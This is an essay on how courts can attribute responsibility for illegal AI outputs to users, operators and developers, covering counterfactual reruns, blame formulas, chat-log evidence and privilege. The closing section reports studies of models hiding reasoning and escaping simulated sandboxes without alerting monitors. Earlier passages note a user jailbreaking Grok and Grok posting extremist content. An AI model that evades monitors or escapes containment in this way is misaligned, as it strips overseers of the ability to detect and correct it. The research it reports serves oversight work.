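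Musk was apparently still not under formal investigation in late August. Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was calling for that step in a book due out on 2 September.

### xAI sues a user

In July 2026, xAI sued a user whom it accuses of bypassing Grok's safeguards to generate illegal images, according to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026). The complaint alleges that the images were sexually explicit and involved minors.

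If the allegations are true, the user is the main offender under the German analysis, and the jailbreak is evidence that he expected a refusal. *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, argues that xAI is presenting itself as the neutral supplier of a tool so that it can put all the liability on individuals in future disputes.

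A judgment against the user would not establish that xAI was neutral. Several people can be responsible for the same image, and a civil court can decide whether a customer broke his contract or misused a service without examining the supplier's state of mind.

The lawsuit could help or hurt xAI in a criminal case. It is evidence that the company does not accept this kind of use, and it gives the ban in xAI's terms some practical force. But it also establishes a date by which xAI knew that somebody had allegedly defeated its safeguards, and roughly how. If the same method still worked months later, a German prosecutor could argue that the company's managers had come to accept the risk. In an English case over fake intimate images of adults, xAI would struggle to prove that it had taken all reasonable steps if it had sued one user but left everyone else able to use the same method.

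## Can a court measure how much of an output came from the user?

A court can often measure how much a user's words raised the chance of an illegal output if an expert can still run the same model. The expert runs it many times with those words and many times without them, then counts the illegal outputs in each set. The experiment cannot measure what the user wanted or knew, although the counts can make the user's account more or less believable.

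### Running the model again

In a counterfactual rerun, the expert would work roughly like this:

1. Load the version of the model that the defendant used, with the same settings, system prompt, earlier conversation and added components.
2. Submit the defendant's prompt many times, letting the random draws vary.
3. Change one thing, such as a phrase or the operator's preset, and submit it just as often.
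4. Ask someone who doesn't know which batch an output came from to decide whether it is prohibited.

Each version needs to be run several times because the output varies by chance. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) argues that a single sample of a model's reasoning is not enough to work out what caused its decision. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, gives the method a theoretical basis. To find out what a model might have written in response to a different prompt, one only needs to submit that prompt enough times to estimate the probabilities of the possible outputs. Changing the temperature setting changes those probabilities, so Beckers treats a model at another temperature as effectively a different model.

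Some researchers also reuse the original random draws when they run the altered prompt. This seems closer to what a court wants, since a trial concerns one particular output. But it requires access to the software that makes the draws, and Beckers points out that it favours answers close to the original. In court, that would bias the experiment towards finding that the user's words made little difference.

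Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated the whole procedure in *Would this change your answer?*, with 30 responses to each prompt. In one test, a Google model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed two of the code's parameters, the model made the mistake in one of 30. Another investigation traced a model's willingness to help an employee secretly bypass a safety review to an instruction in the system prompt to be "direct, honest, and bold". In a third, a model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the user had written "I'm hooked on being accepted". With "I love being accepted" instead, the story stayed a comedy. So a user's words can cause a dark output even if the user had no idea they would.

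Each investigation cost about $1 to $2 in computing fees. Karvonen and colleagues also tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none helped predict which edits would change the model's behaviour. A court should therefore prefer an expert who has rerun the model to one who has only examined its internal activity.

Companies already test which instructions caused their own products to produce harmful output. In July 2025, an update added outdated instructions to xAI's chatbot Grok, which then posted extremist material for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. Willison (2025) reproduces the company's explanation that "multiple ablations and experiments" had identified three lines as the cause. An ablation removes one component to see what changes. One line instructed Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering,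 and the company found that the instructions made Grok reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. A court would want to see the test results behind such an explanation, because an operator has an interest in who is blamed.

### Two invented cases

In an invented example, two defendants used an image service whose operator had added a preset, and an expert ran each version of their prompts 1,000 times.

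| Version | Prohibited outputs, case A | Prohibited outputs, case B |
|---|---|---|
| As the defendant used it | 620 | 30 |
| Without the disputed words | 4 | (the prompt was mild) |
| Without the operator's preset | 590 | 1 |

In case A, the user did almost all of the steering. His disputed words raised the rate from 0.4% to 62%, while removing the preset barely lowered it. That small drop may be noise, because chance would produce a gap of 30 or more about one time in six even if the preset made no difference.

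In case B, the operator's preset accounted for most of the prohibited outputs. The same mild prompt was 30 times as likely to produce one with the preset as without it. The preset added about 30 prohibited outputs per thousand in both cases, but that was 5% of the total in case A and 97% in case B.

In Case B, the expert should run one more experiment, keeping the preset but replacing the mild prompt with an unrelated one. If this also produces 30 prohibited outputs, the user's words contributed nothing. If it produces none, his words did contribute, but he may not have known it, as with the phrase that spoiled the comedy.

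The percentages don't have to add up to 100. Suppose the words and the preset together gave 600 prohibited outputs, while either one alone gave five. Removing either one would prevent 595 of the 600, so each would account for about 99% of the outputs. Neither party could then avoid responsibility by blaming the other.

If instead either the words or the preset alone is enough to produce 600, removing one at a time changes nothing, and a careless expert would conclude that neither matters. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses a related puzzle, in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, but Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Billy didn't throw. Under the paper's definition, Suzy is the cause because the bottle would not have broken if she hadn't thrown and Billy still hadn't either. The expert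 can similarly run the model with neither the words nor the preset.

Experiments of this kind could help the Shanghai court that adjourned the AlienChat appeal to hear from experts.

### Those words, or any words?

Deleting a phrase changes a prompt's length and grammar as well as its meaning, and models can react to any of these. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave a model 919 medical exam questions. Its answer changed in 14.9% of cases when they changed the patient's gender and in 14.1% when they paraphrased one sentence instead. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the first is not by itself evidence of gender bias. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests remained significant.

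Yang and colleagues recommend comparing every deliberate edit with harmless rewording that alters a similar amount of text. In case A, the expert should therefore paraphrase the prompt without changing what it asks for. If the paraphrases still give about 600 prohibited outputs, the request itself mainly explains the result. If they give 50, the original figure was largely due to the prompt's exact wording. The user probably did not foresee that effect, unless his earlier attempts show him adjusting the wording until it worked.

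### Fifty attempts at 3%

The user in case B had a 3% chance of a prohibited output each time he ran his prompt. If he ran it fifty times, the chance of at least one was

$$1 - 0.97^{50} \approx 78\%$$

Without the preset, it would have been about 5%. Both figures assume the runs are independent. If he had fixed the random starting point, he would have got the same picture fifty times. In a chat that carries earlier pictures forward, one prohibited result might make the next more likely.

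The 78% rate matters to his guilt only if he knew it, at least roughly. Even then, 78% falls short of practical certainty, although it might meet the lower English test of "likely" for indecent images of children.

### A formula for blame

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose a way to turn such probabilities into a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1. Let $a$ be what a person did, $a'$ something else he could have done, and $\varphi$ the bad outcome. The formula starts with how much more likely his choice made that outcome:

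$$\delta = \max\big(0,\; P(\varphi \text{ if } a) - P(\varphi \text{ if } a')\big)$$

It then reduces this number if the alternative would have cost him more:

$$\text{blame} = \delta \times \frac{N - \max(c(a') - c(a),\, 0)}{N}$$

Here $c$ is the expected cost of each action, and $N$ is a number larger than any of the costs. Whoever applies the formula chooses $N$, and a larger $N$ makes cost matter less. An action's degree of blame is its highest score against any alternative. Someone who could have saved a stranger only by giving up his own life therefore gets a low score for the stranger's death.

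Suppose everyone in case A knew the measured rates. The user could have deleted the disputed words without losing anything, so he scores at least $0.620 - 0.004 = 0.616$. The operator's score for the alternative of removing the preset is at most 0.03. In case B, if the user could have given up the service without losing anything, he scores about 0.03 for a single run and 0.78 for fifty.

The operator's score in case B depends on how a court describes the outcome. If the outcome is a prohibited output from one prompt, the score is 0.029. If it is at least one prohibited output from a hundred such prompts, the score rises to about 0.86, because the chance of that outcome is 95% with the preset and 10% without it. That higher score falls to 0.43 if removing the preset would have cost the operator half of $N$. Such a formula helps expose the assumptions in an argument about blame, but a jury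 should not treat its result as a measurement.

The formula also requires someone's beliefs about the probabilities, by default those of the person who acted. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would instead use the probabilities that the person ought to have had when, for example, a drunk driver sincerely thinks he is safe or a lazy doctor has not read the warning about a drug.

That choice corresponds to criminal law's distinction between recklessness and negligence. If the user in case B honestly believed that the service never produced such images, his score is 0 when calculated from his own beliefs and 0.78 when calculated from the measured rate. An expert who used the measured rate would judge him by a standard closer to negligence, or to strict liability if no reasonable user could have known the rate either.

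The paper defines intention separately. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if he would not have acted had his action made no difference to it. In one example, Louis bombs a table to kill his cousin Rufus for an inheritance, knowing that Sibella will be sitting there too. He would have planted the bomb even if it could not affect her, so under this definition he did not intend her death. Under the virtual-certainty test, an English jury could still find that he did.

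To apply the definition to a prompt, a court must decide whether the user would still have typed those words if they could not produce anything prohibited. Reruns can help a little. If they show that the disputed words in case A make the pictures illegal and change nothing else about them, the user will have trouble explaining why he added them.

### How much of the text is his?

Another approach measures how much of the information in a text came from the person who wrote the prompt. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, define the human share of an output $y$, given a human input $x$, as

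$$\frac{I(y) - I(y \mid x)}{I(y)}, \qquad I(y) = -\log p(y), \qquad I(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

$I(y)$ measures how surprising the text $y$ would be if the model wrote it without any input, and $I(y \mid x)$ measures how surprising it is given the input $x$. Suppose a model would write a paragraph with probability $2^{-100}$ unprompted and $2^{-40}$ in response to the user's notes. The user's share is then $(100-40)/100$, or 60%.

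Xie and colleagues tested the measure on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. As expected, the measured human share fell as the human supplied less, from a full draft for polishing down to a bare title. They also asked people which text in each of 1,500 pairs had the larger human contribution. The measure matched their answers on 95.93% of the pairs, and a version that doesn't use the human's input matched on 92.87%. This test left out the closest comparisons, since all the pairs differed by more than 0.1 on the measure. In real ChatGPT conversations, one editing request scored 92.86% and one creative writing request 16.14%. The measure also works reasonably well with probabilities from a different model, which is useful because many companies do not release their models' probabilities.

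The measure can mislead a criminal court about who was responsible, though. If a man types "write a letter threatening to burn down my tenant's flat", he gets a low score because the model supplies nearly all of the wording, although the threat was entirely his idea. If a woman pastes in her memoir for polishing and the model inserts one illegal paragraph, she gets a high score for the document although she had nothing to do with the crime. Xie and colleagues warn that their measure covers only text, and that a share of information is not a judgment about creativity or authorship.

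### What happened when a court looked at reruns

The High Court in London weighed experiments of this kind in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a civil trade mark case decided in November 2025. Getty complained that Stable Diffusion sometimes put Getty's watermark on the pictures it generated. The judgment describes how each side ran the model and how little the results proved.

Getty's team mostly used captions from its own website, or reworded versions of them, as prompts. These prompts produced watermarks in older versions of the model. With two newer versions, 2,600 attempts produced none, although further experiments produced a handful. Stability's expert called Getty's experiments a "proof of existence", meaning that they showed the model could produce watermarks but not how often it did. Both experts agreed that the experiments probably overstated the general rate of watermarks, because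 of what Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) calls "prompt bias".

Stability ran 1,000 random prompts from a database of real user prompts and got no watermarks from any of the four versions it tested. Its own expert accepted that this probably understated the rate of watermarks, because the database may over-represent artists. The judge concluded that she could not determine a statistical probability from any of the experiments.

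In Getty, neither side could show what ordinary people type. A criminal case against a user avoids this problem if the prosecutor has the defendant's chat log, which shows exactly what he typed. The problem returns if the defendant is an operator or a developer, because what that defendant knew may depend on how often the product produces illegal material for customers in general.

The High Court also examined who controlled the output. Getty's expert accepted that a more detailed prompt gives the user more control, but said users cannot control the training data or the filters. The judge rejected Stability's argument that users were wholly responsible. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), she found that users had some control and Stability had the most, and it is unclear whether the result would be the same for a user who asked for the watermark.

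A week later, a Munich court held OpenAI responsible when ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. OpenAI had argued that the lyrics would not appear without a user's input, but the court answered that "the defendants, not the users, are responsible" (Euronews, 2025). *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* (Thyagarajan) adds that the court did not consider simple prompts enough to transfer liability to the user. Neither court needed a percentage to decide who was responsible. But both were deciding civil claims about material that came from the training data, so their rulings are a better guide to case B than to case A.

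### When nobody can repeat the experiment

The expert may not be able to get the version of the model that produced the output. A saved copy of a downloadable model doesn't change, but a company can update or withdraw an online model at any time. In *Getty*, the judge treated each version separately because the versions had different training data and filters. Images from an unknown version were of little use.

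Outside tests can recover only some of the missing evidence. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports a method that identifies the underlying model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. The method is much worse at recognising system prompts it has not seen before, ranking a true match above a false one only about 77% of the time. If an operator has deleted its preset, an expert may be able to identify which model was running but not what instructions it had.

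The context may be missing too. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have reacted to something the user said in one of them, so a rerun without that memory would test a different input. With agents, the expert also has to restore the outside world to its earlier state. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this in a test environment. It resets everything to the moment before one step, replaces the agent's action with another and lets the agent continue, repeating the process several times. An expert can't reset someone else's website or an emptied bank account this way, but might build a simulation of them.

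Some reruns would be crimes. To repeat case A with a prompt for sexual images of children, an expert would have to create hundreds of them, and testers have only limited legal protection. The expert could instead test a lawful substitute, such as by asking for fully clothed figures and counting how often the disputed words make them look like children. This evidence is weaker because the model may respond differently to the original request.

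A simple rerun can also miss steering that the user does by choosing among finished outputs. Suppose a harmless-looking prompt gives one prohibited picture in 1,000, and a user runs it all weekend and keeps only the prohibited pictures. Testing the prompt alone would suggest that he contributed very little. The expert should instead rerun his whole procedure, including his rule of stopping only when he has a prohibited picture, which would produce one almost every time.

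### Is there anything to separate?

Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that it is often impossible in practice to separate human and machine contributions. An agent's steps vary by chance, its behaviour adapts to earlier exchanges, and its independence changes as the work goes on. They imagine an agent writing a report on climate policy that shifts the focus from the cost of cutting emissions to the ethics of adapting to them. The user asks for changes, the agent responds, and soon nobody can tell who came up with the final argument. They conclude that the law may have to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent because it cannot tell them apart.

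They accept that attribution is clearer when a system has almost no autonomy or complete autonomy, and they put ordinary image generators near the low-autonomy extreme. Cases A and B are therefore mostly outside their argument.

Mukherjee and Chang write about copyright, patents and civil liability, where it can matter who contributed which part. Even for agents, a prosecutor does not have to divide the output that way. If two people push a car off a cliff, nobody can say which of them moved it the last metre, but a court can still decide whether each of them pushed and what each meant to do.

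The user's contribution is harder to measure in a long conversation. If an expert changes the user's first message, the model will answer differently, and the real user would then have typed something else. The expert cannot replay the user to find out what. The expert can keep the conversation as it was up to message 39, change message 40 and measure what happens next, but that shows only the effect of one message, not everything the user did. A second model could play the user's part, but the results would then depend on how well it imitated the user.

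The proposal to treat human and machine contributions as equivalent would be dangerous in a criminal court. If it meant attributing the agent's choices to the user, he could be convicted of something he neither intended nor foresaw. If the offence requires the user to have intended the illegal element, and nobody can tell whether he or the agent introduced it, the prosecution has failed to prove its case.

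### What could the numbers add to a criminal trial?

Reruns are most useful for testing a specific excuse. If the defendant in case A says that the preset made the images illegal, the prosecution can reply that removing the preset only reduced the number of illegal images from 620 to 590. If he says that the model would have produced them anyway, the prosecution can reply that removing his words reduced the number to four. Neither result proves that he knew what his words would do.

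The 0.4% is also not the probability that he is innocent. Courts have seen this mistake with DNA evidence. In *R v Doheny and Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal said that an expert may tell the jury how rare a DNA profile is, but should not say how likely it is that the defendant left the stain. An expert on reruns could likewise report the rates and leave the jury to decide what the defendant had in mind.

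The rates can help a court infer what a defendant knew when they are combined with evidence of what he did. Suppose the records show that each defendant ran his prompt five times, looked at every picture and then ran it again, but the pictures are gone. In case A, the chance that at least one of the first five was prohibited is $1 - 0.38^5$, or more than 99%. The defendant almost certainly knew that his prompt could produce prohibited pictures when he ran it for the sixth time. In case B, the chance is 14%, so the defendant had probably not seen a prohibited picture.

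The defence has an easier task because it only has to raise a reasonable doubt. In case B, a lawyer could show that an ordinary user with a mild prompt had a 97% chance of getting a lawful picture, and that the operator's preset caused nearly all the exceptions. That should be enough to acquit the user of an offence that requires intent, unless the prosecution has other evidence that he knew about the preset's effect or hoped for it.

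## What do chat and agent records prove in court today?

Chat records usually prove that somebody typed particular words from a particular account. They can be strong evidence of what that person wanted, but they often provide little evidence of what the person saw on the screen or why the model answered as it did. Prosecutors therefore tend to rely on other evidence as well, such as a seized phone, a payment or a confession.

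### From a flagged account to a seized phone

In spring 2026, xAI sent automated reports about a Grok user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for suspected CSAM. The reports covered 37 image files from a ten-day period in April. NCMEC forwarded seven tips, and detectives in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, traced the account's email and internet addresses to Harry Tiffany. They searched his home with a warrant and allegedly found the Grok app on his phone, logged in to the reported account, according to WPXI's *Pennsylvania man accused of creating AI-generated child pornography faces federal charges* (2026). The headline wrongly calls the charges federal. The county's district attorney brought them, according to CBS News' *Pennsylvania man used X's Grok chatbot to create more than 30 images*.

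The company's reports link the images to an account, the subscriber records link the account to a house, and the phone links the account to a person, unless somebody else used the phone. None of these records show what the person asked Grok to do. The reports concerned files "uploaded or shared" through Grok, which could mean pictures the model made or pictures the user supplied.

US law requires online services to report apparent CSAM that they know about, but not to look for it. Fernández (2026), xAI's head of government affairs for the Americas, told a Senate committee chairman that NCMEC had complained in late 2025 about missing details in the company's reports. xAI resubmitted its reports on 28,255 users, and its reports now include names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, along with internet addresses and session data. These details help police find a suspect but provide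 little evidence of the suspect's state of mind.

The absence of a report is weak evidence that a user did nothing wrong. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026) describes a civil complaint alleging that a man made 7,000 sexually explicit images from one photograph of his stepdaughter, and that xAI's system sent a tip only after one especially violent prompt. The number of reports is also unclear. Fernández counted more than 127,000 in 2026 by 22 April, but xAI put the year's total at 73,604 in its own lawsuit in July, according to Quartz (2026). To show how much xAI knew, a prosecutor would first have to find out what each figure includes.

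Companies must preserve reported material for a year. Before 2024 the period was 90 days, which was often too short. In a North Carolina case described by the U.S. Department of Justice, NCMEC received a tip in April 2023 and the police acted on it in December. Companies must also preserve reasonably accessible files that give context. These might include a system prompt, but the statute does not mention one.

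American courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that they did, even though Google's software had matched the files to known images. Two other appeals courts have let the police open such files without a warrant, because a match leaves almost no doubt about what a file shows. That reasoning is weaker for a newly generated picture, because it matches no known image and the software can only estimate what it shows.

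Police normally need a warrant to get the prompts themselves. Court Watch's *FBI got Grok to hand over prompts used to create nonconsensual porn* reports that the FBI obtained one in January 2026 while investigating a man accused of harassing a couple. The bureau received prompts that had generated about 200 pornographic videos.

### When the messages matter more than the pictures

Hugh Nelson, from Bolton in England, used 3D modelling software with an AI face-transfer function to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images. His customers, mostly relatives, family friends and neighbours of the children, sent him the photographs. The police identified him by tracing their payments.

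Rackham (2025), in *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material*, explains that the chats were the most important data because they could show that there had been an original photograph, which investigators often did not have. Nelson's images looked like cartoons, so they did not count as pseudo-photographs, and prosecutors would normally have treated them as "prohibited images", a less serious category. But the Protection of Children Act 1978 also covers an image "derived from the whole or part of a photograph".

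On this basis, the police classed 1,807 images that Nelson had made and 119 that he had distributed in eight chats as indecent photographs. Another 1,391 stayed in the lesser category because nothing linked them to a source photograph. Two similar cartoons could therefore lead to different charges because of a message that came with one of them.

Nelson pleaded guilty and received a sentence of more than 20 years. Rackham calls the result "stated case law", but a Crown Court case does not bind other judges, so another defendant could still dispute this reading of the Act. The chats were with people, not a model. In a case about generated images, a message to a customer or friend may likewise be stronger evidence of intent than the prompt.

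### Can a jury see the chat log?

Prosecutors can usually authenticate a chat log in US federal court, because the Federal Rules of Evidence require only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the log is genuine. A certificate from the AI company can establish that its system produced the log, but not who was typing, so prosecutors look for details in the conversation that point to the defendant.

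The hearsay rule restricts the use of out-of-court statements to prove that their contents are true, but it does not stop prosecutors from using a defendant's own prompts against him. A model's replies are generally not hearsay either, because the rule covers statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit applied this reasoning to map coordinates that Google Earth generated automatically.

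A chatbot's reply often doesn't have to be accurate to be useful as evidence. If a chatbot told a poisoner that a certain dose was lethal, and he read the answer, the log is evidence of what he believed even if the chatbot was wrong. To prove that the dose was lethal, the prosecutor should call a toxicologist. A draft federal rule, published for comment in August 2025, would apply the reliability standard for expert witnesses to some machine output that a party offers without an expert.

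In England, a machine's statement that depends on information from a person is evidence of the stated fact only if somebody proves that the information was accurate. English courts also presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence otherwise. That presumption helped convict innocent Post Office branch managers on evidence from faulty accounting software. It is even less useful for a chatbot, which can invent things while working properly.

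### Planning, knowledge, motive or curiosity

A prompt can be evidence of a plan if the user asked for something he would need to carry out the crime, such as when a building is busiest. It can show knowledge if the answer described a danger. It can also suggest a motive, as the Grok videos might if they depicted someone the suspect was harassing. American judges may admit evidence of a defendant's other wrongs for purposes like these, but not to show that he is the sort of person who commits crimes.

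Someone may type an incriminating prompt out of curiosity, such as a question about poisons after watching a television drama, so the prompt alone does not show why they asked. A prosecutor's case is stronger if the user asked about his own circumstances, acted on the answer or kept rewording the request after refusals.

The timing of a chat also affects what it can prove. Ryan Schaefer, a student in Missouri, damaged 17 cars after a party. About ten minutes after leaving the scene, he began an hour-long conversation with ChatGPT in which he admitted what he had done and asked whether the police could trace it to him. Tech Times UK's *'Don't Admit Anything'* (2026) reports that ChatGPT warned him that messages could become evidence. The police found the conversation after he gave them his phone and password. He pleaded guilty to felony property damage and received five years' probation and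 200 hours of community service.

The conversation was excellent evidence that Schaefer had damaged the cars. It was weaker evidence of what he was thinking at the time because it came afterwards, but smashing the windscreens of one car after another is itself strong evidence that he acted deliberately.

The best precedent on whether chats prove criminal intent involves chats between people. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, discussed kidnapping, killing and eating women on a fetish website, and searched the internet for methods. Prosecutors accepted that most of his chats were fantasy but said that those with a few people were real. A jury convicted him of conspiracy to kidnap. The trial judge overturned that verdict, and in *United States v. Valle* (2015) an appeals court agreed, partly because the supposedly real chats had the same features as the fantasies. The dates he had discussed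 for kidnappings had passed without anyone attempting one.

Conspiracy law does not cover chats with a model, but distinguishing fantasy from a plan in those chats would be at least as hard as in conspiracy cases, because chatbots are designed to continue fictional scenarios.

The count of queries can also be wrong. At Casey Anthony's murder trial in Florida in 2011, prosecutors told the jury that someone had visited a web page about chloroform 84 times on the family's computer. The designer of the forensic software later found that the page had been visited only once. Anthony's mother testified that she had made the searches herself. The jury acquitted Anthony of murder, although it had other reasons to doubt the prosecution's case.

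Courts have put few chatbot records to a similar test, because many defendants plead guilty. In May 2026 an Iowa man pleaded guilty in a case where the evidence included a tip from the social network Tagged (U.S. Department of Justice, *Sioux City Man Pleads Guilty to Possessing Child Pornography*, 2026). In December a Pennsylvania man admitted using AI to put four real children's faces on abuse images (Thrasher, *Bucks County man pleads guilty to using AI*, 2026). A guilty plea doesn't show whether a jury would have drawn the same conclusion from the records.

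### Are conversations with a chatbot privileged?

A defendant who consults a public chatbot on his own initiative probably cannot keep the conversation from prosecutors. Bradley Heppner was the target of a federal securities fraud investigation. HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026) reports that he used Claude to prepare about 31 documents after receiving a grand jury subpoena, and that the FBI seized them when it searched his home. The documents analysed his legal exposure and possible defences using information from his lawyers, according to the NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI functions as an interlocutor*.

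In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff let the government inspect documents that a defendant had created using Claude. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Day on Torts' *No Privilege for AI* explains that the documents failed at least two parts of that test and probably all three. Claude is not a lawyer, and the communications were not confidential because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to disclose users' data to the authorities. The documents did not become privileged when the defendant later gave them to his lawyers.

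Heppner also relied on the work product doctrine, which protects material that a party or his lawyer prepares for litigation, but Rakoff rejected this argument too. Heppner's lawyers conceded that they had not told him to use Claude. If they had, Rakoff wrote in a passage quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel*, Claude might have counted as the lawyers' agent. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes that the ruling leaves open whether a non-public tool or a different privacy policy would change the result.

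AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* contrasts the case with *Warner v. Gilbarco*, in which a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion. The conflict is narrower than it looks because *Warner* was a civil case and the party had no lawyer, so she had to do her own preparation. Also, telling almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, but a party usually loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it.

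In *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, Curl and Kshirsagar (2026) call Rakoff's ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. The comparison is a good reason to protect someone who uses a chatbot to translate a letter to his lawyer. It fits Heppner less well, because he asked Claude for analysis and did not use it only to communicate with his lawyers. The ruling also does not require a court to treat Claude as a person, because Heppner shared the information with Anthropic, a company outside the attorney-client relationship.

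Documents like these are of limited use to a prosecutor trying to prove intent. Heppner wrote them after he learned of the investigation, so although they might contain admissions, they are only indirect evidence of what he intended when the alleged fraud took place.

### What the usual record leaves out

The log a user can download, or the screenshots the police take from his phone, typically contain the prompts and the final answers. Four other things can change their meaning:

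- *The system prompt.* Without it, a jury cannot tell whether the operator told the model to be more explicit, as the Shanghai court found that AlienChat's creators had done.
- *The model version and settings.* An expert needs these for a rerun, but "Grok" or "ChatGPT" on a screenshot does not identify which version answered.
- *Discarded outputs.* Three illegal pictures in a folder could be everything the user generated, or the three he chose from 300. Many products also let a user edit a prompt or regenerate an answer, after which the screen shows only the latest version.
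- *Whether the user looked.* A company's server can record that it sent an image, but not that anyone saw it. The phone may hold better evidence, such as the 12-second thumbnail in the Williams case.

A partial transcript can make an innocent user look guilty. Suppose a prosecutor shows the jury the question "How many of these tablets would kill a child?" but leaves out the previous message, which says that the user's toddler has just got into her grandmother's medicine. The jury could mistake a panicked question for evidence of planning.

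An incomplete log can also make a guilty user look innocent. It might contain only "Make her look more natural" and a picture the model should not have produced. But the user may have uploaded his colleague's photograph and explained what he wanted a week before, in a chat the product remembered. Someone who sees only the last conversation would wrongly blame the model for going further than the user asked.

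### How can a defendant get the rest?

A defendant can start by looking for records in his own chatbot account, because most large chatbot services let users export their conversations. If the prosecution shows the jury part of a log, Federal Rule of Evidence 106 lets him require that the jury also see any other part that fairness requires, even if that part would otherwise be hearsay. The rule only helps if someone still has that part of the log.

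American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the defence, and must let the defendant inspect certain other material that is important to preparing his case. Both duties cover only what the government holds, and the system prompt is usually on the company's servers, so the defendant needs a subpoena to get it. Under *United States v. Nixon* (1974), he must show that the material is relevant, admissible and specifically identified. Identifying a document he has never seen is difficult, but "the system prompt in force for my account at 9.14 p.m. on 3 March" should be specific enough. If the company objects that its instructions are a trade secret, a judge can let only the lawyers and experts read them.

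English police must pursue all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect, and prosecutors must disclose material that might undermine their case or help the defence. A defendant can ask the court to summon a company in England to produce records. A summons is of little use against an American company with no English office, so the defendant may have to persuade the police to request the records.

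If the company has already deleted the records, the defendant may have no remedy. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that losing potentially useful evidence violates due process only if the police acted in bad faith, and a company's routine deletion of its logs after 30 days is not police conduct. The defendant's lawyer can still tell the jury that the prosecution cannot show what instructions the model had.

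### Does a model's written reasoning show why it acted?

Many models write out a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer or use a tool. This text can help to establish causation, but it is no substitute for a human's guilty mind. For example, if an agent used a stolen password, its reasoning may refer to the user's instruction or to a command hidden in a web page.

The defendant's log may not include the original text of the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that AI companies offer, found that in May OpenAI gave customers summaries of its models' reasoning and a count of the hidden tokens. Anthropic could return fuller reasoning or a summary written by a model, but some of its models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary is a paraphrase, so its exact wording is not a sound basis for cross-examining a witness.

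Even the original text can mislead. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes questions about influence (why a model did something) from questions about process (which steps it took). A log might accurately list the steps of a break-in but omit the instruction that prompted it. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports on research in which monitoring could fail when the model's reasoning was the main clue that something was wrong.

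Two large studies in late 2026 suggest that this evidence is getting weaker. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the UK AI Security Institute's December report, found that many of the properties that let outsiders oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026) gives the main results:

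- *Unwritten reasoning.* OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.
- *Control over what they write.* Recent models are better at leaving out specified content when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
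- *Hidden actions.* Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, against less than 15% for earlier models.

The last figure excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. Counting those, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs. The version tested was a pre-release one with its safeguards off. The results show that a clean log is weak evidence that nothing happened, but not that any particular log is incomplete, because the institute has no figures for how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

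OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they do write. Better basic training and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful results, can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but expects written reasoning to become harder to rely on as models improve. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's reasoning already contains less "incriminating information about the model's misbehavior".

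A court should therefore give more weight to what an agent's written reasoning includes than to what it omits. If an agent wrote a detailed plan to enter a server and then followed it step by step, the plan probably guided its actions, but an agent that wrote no plan may still have had one. When an agent gives a reason for its choice, such as "the user wants this done whatever the cost", rerunning it with that factor changed can test whether the reason affected the choice.

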